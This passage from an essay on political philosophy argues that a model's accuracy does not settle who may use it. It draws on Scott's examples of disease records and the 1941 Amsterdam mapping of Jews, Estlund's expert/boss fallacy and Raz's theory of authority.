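The accuracy of a model's representations doesn't settle who has the right to use the model, or for what. Scott gives examples of accurate information with opposite uses. Disease records allowed American health authorities to recognise AIDS as a new illness. In 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam officials mapped where the city's Jews lived, and the accuracy of such records made it easier for the occupiers to deport Jews.

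The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the general mistake of thinking that someone who knows better may therefore give orders. For example, a doctor with a perfect scan still needs the patient's consent to operate.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gives knowledge a larger role. It holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by using their own judgement. An accurate model of a river could help a flood agency meet this condition when it orders an evacuation. But Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. The condition also depends on the reasons of the people who must obey, not those of whoever made the model. The foresters' tables would have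 failed this condition however accurately they predicted timber, because villagers also used the forest for grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the tables did not record.
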